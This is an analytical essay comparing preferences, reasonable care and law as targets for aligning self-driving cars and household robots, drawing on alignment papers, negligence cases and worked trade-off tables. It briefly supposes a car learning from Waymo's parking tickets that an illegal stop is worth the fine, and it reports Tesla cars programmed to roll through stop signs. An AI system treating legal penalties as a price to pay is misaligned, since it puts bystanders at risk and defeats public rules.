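A household robot may have to decide whether to hand someone a knife or leave a pan on the stove while a child is in the kitchen. No traffic code covers such choices. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers tried to derive rules from evidence of what goes wrong. They used AI models to generate undesirable situations from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports, then to summarize rules that would prevent those situations. The resulting written list is called a "constitution", and a model checks a robot's proposed action against it.

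A further step tests the rules on difficult cases and automatically rewrites them, usually in more general terms. In an invented example, "never hand a child a kitchen knife" might become "never hand anyone an object they cannot use safely". The second rule covers more cases, but it is nearly a standard of care, and the model has to judge what "safely" means.

The researchers' test, the ASIMOV benchmark, measures how often a model agrees with people about which actions are desirable. The agreement rate was 84.3 percent with the best generated constitution, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. Because the questions concentrate on hazards that a robot might seldom meet, the remaining disagreement, on about one question in six, isn't an accident rate. Google DeepMind released an expanded benchmark with video later in 2025.

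This method uses preferences to test written rules, which anyone can read and criticize, unlike a reward model's score. The hospital reports also tie the rules to real harm, much as negligence law develops through accidents. But the reports cover only injuries, not safe uses. Kitchen knives send many people to the hospital partly because so many people cook. To apply Judge Hand's formula, a designer would also need to know how often people use knives safely and how much trouble a robot would cause by refusing to pass one.

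Ordinary negligence and product liability law would apply if a household robot hurt someone, but no settled law defines reasonable care for such a robot. A court might compare it with a careful housekeeper, babysitter or nurse, depending on the task, and each would be expected to notice different things. Factory robots are easier to regulate because technical standards such as ISO 10218 cover guards, speed and contact with workers, and employers can train the people nearby.

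The case for following preferences is stronger in the home than on the road, because an owner who sets her robot to carry hot soup past her own chair takes most of the risk herself. That argument fails when the robot carries the soup past a toddler or a guest, who did not choose the setting.

### Rules, professions and ratings

| Machine | Specific rules | Standard of care | Role of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
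| Ships | Many, with few numbers | The practice of skilled sailors | Almost none |
| Drones | Many, with firm numbers | A ban on careless or reckless flying | Almost none |
| Delivery robots | Few, varying by place | Ordinary care, with little guidance | Customers' ratings may influence design |
| Household robots | Almost none about behavior | Not settled | People's judgments test the written rules |

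Ratings matter most for machines with the least law governing them. Ships can do without ratings because sailors have trained each other, and courts have judged ship collisions, for well over a century. Sidewalk robots have no comparable profession, but their designers could turn to orientation and mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around safely. These specialists already know what makes a sidewalk passable, and could judge a robot's conduct much as an experienced captain judges a ship's.

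## What the cases show about the arguments for each target

Courts judge a ship's captain by what skilled sailors do, whatever the passengers might have preferred. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly want every AI system held to a standard that fits its job and that the people it affects have negotiated.

### The case against preferences

Their paper argues against assumptions that many AI researchers share: that preferences capture what people value, that acting rationally means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that a machine behaves well if it does this for one person or many. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

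A rater's choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. A rater who picks the slow roll over the full stop may dislike delay, trust the car to detect hazards, or have misjudged its speed in the clip. A machine that learns only the choice may repeat it where the reason no longer applies. Rational choice theory also doesn't determine which preferences a machine ought to act on, since someone can consistently enjoy frightening cyclists without violating any of its axioms.

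Raters are often judging how well an answer meets a standard rather than reporting their own wishes, as when researchers ask them whether a chatbot's answer is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that training on such ratings already aims at a standard, although engineers describe it as learning preferences. They propose that the people affected choose the standard openly, and for self-driving cars they give the example of following the rules of the road.

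Waymo's benchmark fits that description, because a rater who deducts 2 points for an illegal maneuver is applying a standard. The case of the school buses in Austin is harder, because knowing that a car's role comes with norms doesn't settle which norm takes priority. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses, which is a sensible norm in traffic, but the cars followed it when they should have stayed stopped.

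Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. The British workshops support this only in part. Most participants came to accept "careful and competent" as the standard but disagreed about how many drivers already met it, so their agreement on the phrase did not settle how the car should drive.

*Position* (2026) challenges the use of preferences more broadly, arguing that even coherent preferences that a community accepts can lead it toward collapse, and that AI should follow what people aspire to on reflection. Driving offers a mild example of the contrast between preferences and aspirations. Most drivers roll through stop signs, yet urban drivers in the British workshops said that an incident-free trip wasn't enough if the driver had broken rules. A car built on such answers would be stricter than one that copied drivers.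 But aspirations are easy to state in a workshop, where participants aren't under pressure to get to work on time.

### The case for law

Rane starts from the kind of mistakes machines make. Engineers usually count errors, but other people can work around a mistake more easily if a reasonable person might make it. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the incident counted as one more injury in a table of crash rates, even though no careful driver would have made that mistake.

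Rane also explains how precisely a person must foresee harm. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of one machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back into the machine, which exploded. The company was liable even though nobody could have predicted the rat, because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using gasoline near a lit heater.

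The same reasoning applies to the Santa Monica collision. A child running into the road is an obvious danger outside a school at drop-off time, even though Waymo could not have predicted that a particular girl would run out from behind a particular SUV. This does not settle whether 17 mph was slow enough.

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, is more concerned with where a machine's values should come from. Nobody can list every situation a machine will face and the right action in each. People who write contracts and statutes have the same problem, and they fill the gaps with standards such as "reasonable". Nay proposes that machines learn these standards from past legal decisions, and learn from public law what they should generally not do to third parties. Nay argues that surveys and paid labelers have no authoritative way to combine people's views, whereas democracies have legislatures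 and courts for that purpose.

The legal record offers little guidance in some situations where a self-driving car would need it. No court ruled on Tesla's rolling stops, for example, and the Miami jury did not have to explain its verdict.

A machine could also learn the wrong lesson from some of the record. Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* treats the consequences of breaking the law as useful data for a machine. But a machine could learn from Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco that an illegal stop costs about $115 and is often worth it. Nay would reply that law matters here as an expression of what people want, so the machine should learn from the ban as well as the fine. Someone then has to decide which parts of the record express public values and which only show what the police tolerate.

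Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) add an argument from legitimacy in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. AI companies mostly write their systems' specifications with little public input. In a working democracy, legislators debate rules in the open, courts give reasons for their decisions, and voters can press for changes. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat law as a "lower bound" on acceptable behavior, to which other methods can add.

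Democratic accountability is the most persuasive of the legal arguments when applied to rolling stops. Idaho's legislature passed a law to change its stop-sign rule for cyclists, while Tesla wrote its own exception into software. Even if Tesla's six conditions were sensible, a cyclist who objected to them had no representative to complain to and no vote on the next version.

### The case for preferences

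The theoretical defense comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose 1955 theorem Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out before criticizing it. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the machine's preferences satisfy the axioms too. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, so does the machine. Then the value *U* that the machine gives an outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of the values that the *n* people give it:

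$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi argued for weighting people's preferences equally, because someone who did not know which of those people they would be should assume an equal chance of being each one. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a related ethics based on satisfying preferences.

Summing everyone's gains and losses answers part of the complaint that raters leave people out. The sum includes the cyclist behind the hedge, so a panel of only passengers is badly chosen by the theory's own standard. If these gains and losses could be measured in dollars and counted equally, a self-driving car would roll through a stop sign only when the time saved was worth more than the expected injuries. This rule is nearly Judge Hand's formula for negligence, so rater preferences and reasonable care are much closer in their ideal forms than they first appear.

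Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that one person's gain is often not comparable with another's, and that ordinary training doesn't calculate Harsanyi's sum anyway. When several people supply the comparisons, the usual method is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting system that scores options by rank. The method records which option each person prefers but not how much is at stake for them.

Suppose a self-driving minibus can save each of its nine passengers three seconds by rolling past a stop sign, with a one-in-a-million risk of injuring a cyclist. At the illustrative values used for Tesla's rolling stops, the passengers' time savings are worth 15 cents in total, and the cyclist's expected loss is 20 cents. Harsanyi's sum is therefore higher if the minibus stops, but if all ten people voted in their own interest, rolling would win nine to one.

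The practical argument for following rater preferences is that engineers need an answer now and often can't get one from the law. Many of a machine's choices, such as how a household robot arranges a shelf, are outside the law altogether. Kolt and colleagues accept that law covers only a small part of what a community values, and Nay would let a user's chosen ethical framework guide a machine in some matters the law doesn't cover.

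Reasonable care is also vague until a court applies it, and courts can be reluctant to make it more precise. Rane describes a Nevada trial judge who told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale from zero to ten. The state's supreme court rejected this in 1983, calling the concept "inherently qualitative". That case concerned criminal guilt, but training a planner requires the kind of number the judge offered, and Waymo's raters provide one, also on a ten-point scale. Rane answers the charge of vagueness by arguing that people manage well enough with a shared sense of what is reasonable, since few disputes reach a courtroom. But engineers still have to build that sense, which people already have, into the machine.

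*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a related problem. A machine that optimizes for the letter of the law may satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose. If it follows the law's spirit instead, it has to infer what the rule is for, so designers again face the problem of teaching it human values. For example, a car could comply with a stop-sign rule by halting at the line for a tenth of a second, without using the stop to check for traffic. A car that inferred the sign's purpose might treat a slow approach with a good view as serving it equally well, roughly as Tesla did.

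Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators write many laws expecting only partial enforcement, so a machine that complies perfectly may behave in a way nobody intended. Their example is a self-driving car that won't exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. This supports a narrow exception for emergencies, which a legislature could write, but it gives little support to Tesla's profiles, which adjust the car's speed on ordinary trips.

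The law also differs from place to place and changes slowly. The differences are manageable for cars, because a car can detect its location and follow the local rules, whereas a chatbot's user and developer may be on different continents. Preferences vary just as much from place to place, as the ten-country experiments on reasonableness found. The law's slowness is a harder problem, since the Miami verdict came six years after the crash, while a company can collect new ratings within weeks.

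The case for following preferences is strongest for comfort and style. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *STAGE* that people will expect an automated car to drive much as they do. Their method learns a user's style from comparisons and represents it as a single value on a continuous scale, which the car uses in choosing its actions. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow decisions where people willingly trade one good for another, such as time for comfort. How briskly a car pulls away on an empty road is one such decision.

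The simulator studies of driving style cast some doubt on the claim about users, since participants in one study rated a replay of their own driving below a gentler style. That is a reason to ask passengers what they want instead of copying how they drive, but not a reason to ignore their preferences.

It is harder to keep a passenger's tastes from affecting safety. *Drive My Way* proposes a car that responds to remarks such as "I'm late for work". Its training reward combines safety, efficiency and comfort, and a language model helps choose their weights to suit the instruction. An aggressive instruction raises the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency. The instruction also affects how many seconds from a collision the car must stay to earn the safety reward. A passenger may reasonably choose a firmer ride, but the passenger's lateness is no reason for a pedestrian to accept a smaller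 safety margin.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

When a robotaxi hurries, its passengers arrive sooner and its owner can sell the next trip earlier. Most of the added danger falls on people outside the car, who are unprotected and get nothing in return. Some of this evens out over a lifetime, because passengers also walk. But a child or a blind person who is often on the sidewalk and seldom rides in a robotaxi gets mostly the risk.

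Negligence law makes the driver responsible for people who never agreed to anything. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes a driver's duty toward pedestrians as asymmetrical. The driver must proceed defensively and anticipate what others might do, including things that make an accident more likely, while a passenger who rates the ride has no such duty.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated what happens when a self-driving car takes other people's risk into account. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision, which can differ for the two parties. If a car and a cyclist collide, the cyclist is far worse off, and a driver who has the self-driving car in a blind spot can't predict its movements as well as it can predict the driver's. One version of the car's planner minimized only the risk to its own car, another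 minimized only the risk to everyone else, and a third minimized the average of the two.

Across 683 scenarios, the planner that averaged the risks put 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk on its own car than the self-regarding planner did, but it reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The planner that considered only others' risk had the highest total risk because it put so much on its own car. At a T-junction, the self-regarding car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the other two stopped and let a vehicle pass.

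The other vehicles in these simulations didn't react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict it, so the percentages are specific to the model. The results still suggest that a modest sacrifice by the people in the car can bring a considerably larger benefit to people outside it. Research by Bonnefon and others in 2016 suggests that buyers may not volunteer to make that sacrifice.

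This counts heavily against learning speed or assertiveness from owners and passengers. It counts less against paid raters, because they gain nothing when the car arrives early, and Waymo's instructions tell them to deduct points for unsafe driving. Most annotators in *The Reasonable Crowd* also put a pedestrian's safety ahead of a vehicle's when they had to choose. Members of such panels won't suffer if they overlook someone, and they may never have had to cross a road in a wheelchair, but this is a weaker objection.

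The law can also leave the risk with bystanders. If the minibus's risk of injuring the cyclist were one in two million, her expected loss would be 10 cents and the passengers' gain 15 cents. Setting aside the stop-sign law, Judge Hand's formula would allow the minibus to roll through the stop sign, and if the cyclist was hurt, she would bear the loss. Under Britain's 2018 Act, by contrast, the insurer would pay her without proof of carelessness if the self-driving vehicle caused the accident.

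Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention other ways to protect the people most exposed. Designers could choose annotators from the people a system is most likely to harm, or give decisive weight to whoever objects most strongly. They also suggest giving a veto to writers whose copyrighted stories an AI might copy. On the road, a veto over single maneuvers would stop traffic, since almost any movement puts somebody at slight risk. A veto over policies makes more sense. For example, a panel of parents and cyclists could reject rolling stops near schools without reviewing each one.

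Another complication is whether careless people's safety should count for less. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a method that shares risk among road users but gives less weight to those responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. This is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from running out in front of cars they know will stop. The method also accounts for the fact that pedestrians and cyclists bring less danger into traffic than cars do. In the Santa Monica case, it might have given the girl less weight because she ran across the street, but more because she was on foot.

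Under negligence law, a pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce her compensation, but the driver must still watch for her. The first *Restatement* also exempts children from the ordinary standard of care, so it would be hard to defend giving less weight to a nine-year-old's safety because she acted like a child her age.

### Three ways of combining the targets

Few designers would follow one target alone. They could combine targets with a weighted sum, which scores each option for preference, care and obedience to traffic rules, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. *Drive My Way* and the swerving policy trained by Mbrice and colleagues both combine their goals this way. A weighted sum handles small trade-offs smoothly, but a high enough preference score can outweigh any breach of care or traffic rules, and the public would have trouble inferring the weights from the car's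 behavior.

Another approach first removes every option outside some limit, then picks the one people like best from the rest, so an excluded option can't be chosen however popular it is. Krasowski and Althoff's simulated ships chose among lawful maneuvers this way. The designer still has to decide where the limit lies and what the machine should do if no options are left.

When rules are ranked, as in *The Reasonable Crowd*, the choice between two options depends on the highest-ranked rule that one breaks more than the other. People can read the ranking and argue about it, but the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs the largest breach of a lower one.

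### A blocked lane

A van has stopped in the car's lane, and a cyclist has stopped beside it, 2.4 meters from the solid center line. The car is 1.9 meters wide, so it can stay off the line only by passing within half a meter of her. It could also cross the line and give her plenty of room, since the oncoming lane is visibly empty. Or it could wait about a minute for the van to move.

In this example, local law sets no minimum distance for passing a cyclist, and nobody may cross a solid line for convenience. (Many places require a minimum gap, and British law would allow the crossing if it was necessary to pass a stationary vehicle.) The figures in the table are invented. Time is worth $20 an hour, as before. The squeeze has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $200,000 injury, and the crossing has a one-in-10-million chance of a head-on crash that costs $1 million. Each score is out of 10.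 The preference scores come from passengers, who slightly prefer the squeeze because crossing requires a five-second pause to check the other lane.

| Option | Cost of delay | Expected harm | Preference | Care | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 33 cents | About zero | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Squeeze past | Zero | $2.00 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Cross the line | 3 cents | 10 cents | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Under Judge Hand's formula, the squeeze is careless because waiting costs 33 cents and avoids $2 of expected harm. Crossing passes the same test because waiting another 55 seconds, worth 31 cents, would avoid only 10 cents of expected harm.

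With weights of 0.5 for preference, 0.3 for care and 0.2 for traffic rules, the squeeze scores

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6.6$$

Waiting scores 6.5 and crossing scores 6.2, so the car squeezes past. The next table shows how modest changes to the weights produce each of the other answers.

| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Preferences alone | Squeeze past |
| Weighted sum (0.5 preference, 0.3 care, 0.2 rules) | Squeeze past |
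| Weighted sum (0.5 preference, 0.4 care, 0.1 rules) | Cross the line |
| Weighted sum (0.3 preference, 0.4 care, 0.3 rules) | Wait |
| Preferences within traffic rules | Squeeze past |
| Preferences within reasonable care | Cross the line |
| Preferences within both limits | Wait |
| Ranked rules: cyclist's safety, road markings, progress | Wait |
| Ranked rules: cyclist's safety, progress, road markings | Cross the line |

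Traffic rules, used as a lower bound on good driving, can be too strict and too lenient in the same scene. Here they rule out crossing, which is unlawful but fairly safe, and allow squeezing, which is lawful but reckless. Passengers prefer squeezing to waiting, so a car limited only by traffic rules chooses to squeeze, the most dangerous option. In *Tedla v. Ellman*, the court refused to read the law in a way that pushed pedestrians into greater danger, but a filter that checks only for breaches can't make that kind of exception.

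The limit set by reasonable care depends on the facts. If a bend hid part of the oncoming lane and the chance of a head-on crash rose above about one in 3.3 million, the expected harm would exceed the value of the 55 seconds, and the car would have to wait. The traffic rule is the same with or without the bend, which makes it easy to program and check, but applying the care limit correctly requires the company to estimate the chance of rare events accurately.

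The care limit also leaves the company exposed in court. If the car hit somebody while crossing, an American judge might treat the breach of the traffic rule as negligent in itself, without weighing 31 cents against 10. Tedla's excuse would probably fail, because the car could have safely obeyed the line by waiting. A maneuver can therefore be careful under Hand's formula even when the law does not excuse the traffic violation.

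Using both limits avoids these problems but takes a minute longer. Britain's Act takes roughly this approach by requiring a vehicle to travel both safely and legally. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) suggests that the Act's comparison with human drivers could help designers justify trade-offs, but that it is too early to judge without detailed regulations.

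If the van stays all afternoon, the car needs a way past it. The strict ranking that puts road markings above progress would keep the car waiting until evening, because no delay could justify touching the line. A weighted sum would eventually send the car across the line if the penalty for delay kept growing, but it might send the car past the cyclist first. Under German law, a human supervisor could approve the crossing, so an identifiable person would make the exception and could explain it.

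Within both limits, engineers can still use rater preferences to set how gently the car brakes behind the van and how it pulls away afterward. Raters from outside the car can also help engineers find out whether half a meter feels dangerous to a cyclist.

### The cases compared

In the real cases, the authorities acted on broken rules, evidence of danger, or a jury's view of what a company should have done, not on ratings. The rules and reasonable care required the same thing in the cases of the stopped school buses and the closed freeway. They differed most clearly in *Tedla v. Ellman*.

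| Case | What raters or users favored | What the rule said | What care required | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops | Drivers who switched the feature on chose to roll | Stop fully | Unsettled, because nobody measured the injury rate | NHTSA met Tesla twice, and Tesla recalled 53,822 cars |
| Keeping up with speeding traffic | Tesla's users can choose faster profiles | Obey the limit | Usually the limit, with a possible excuse during a tight merge | The Dutch regulator approved a smaller margin, and Sweden's transport agency opposed the function |
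| Stopped school buses | No ratings; five other drivers passed the bus in one Austin incident | Stay stopped | Stay stopped | NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's recall worked |
| Santa Monica collision | No ratings | No more than 25 mph, and less if conditions require it | Disputed: 17 mph or slower | NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating |
| Key Largo crash | The driver expected the car to warn him and brake | Stop at the sign | The driver should have watched the road, and the jury also faulted Tesla | The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, and Tesla appealed |
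| Waymos on a closed freeway | No ratings | Stay out | Stay out | California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways |
| *Tedla v. Ellman* | No ratings | Walk on the left | Walk on the right, where traffic was lighter | The court excused the breach |
| Sidewalk robots | Customers want fast delivery | Varies by place | Leave room for wheelchairs and scooters | A Chicago alderman refused to allow them |
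| Britain's draft principles | Most workshop groups wanted drivers to anticipate hazards and obey the law | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | At least match a careful and competent driver | The government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027 |
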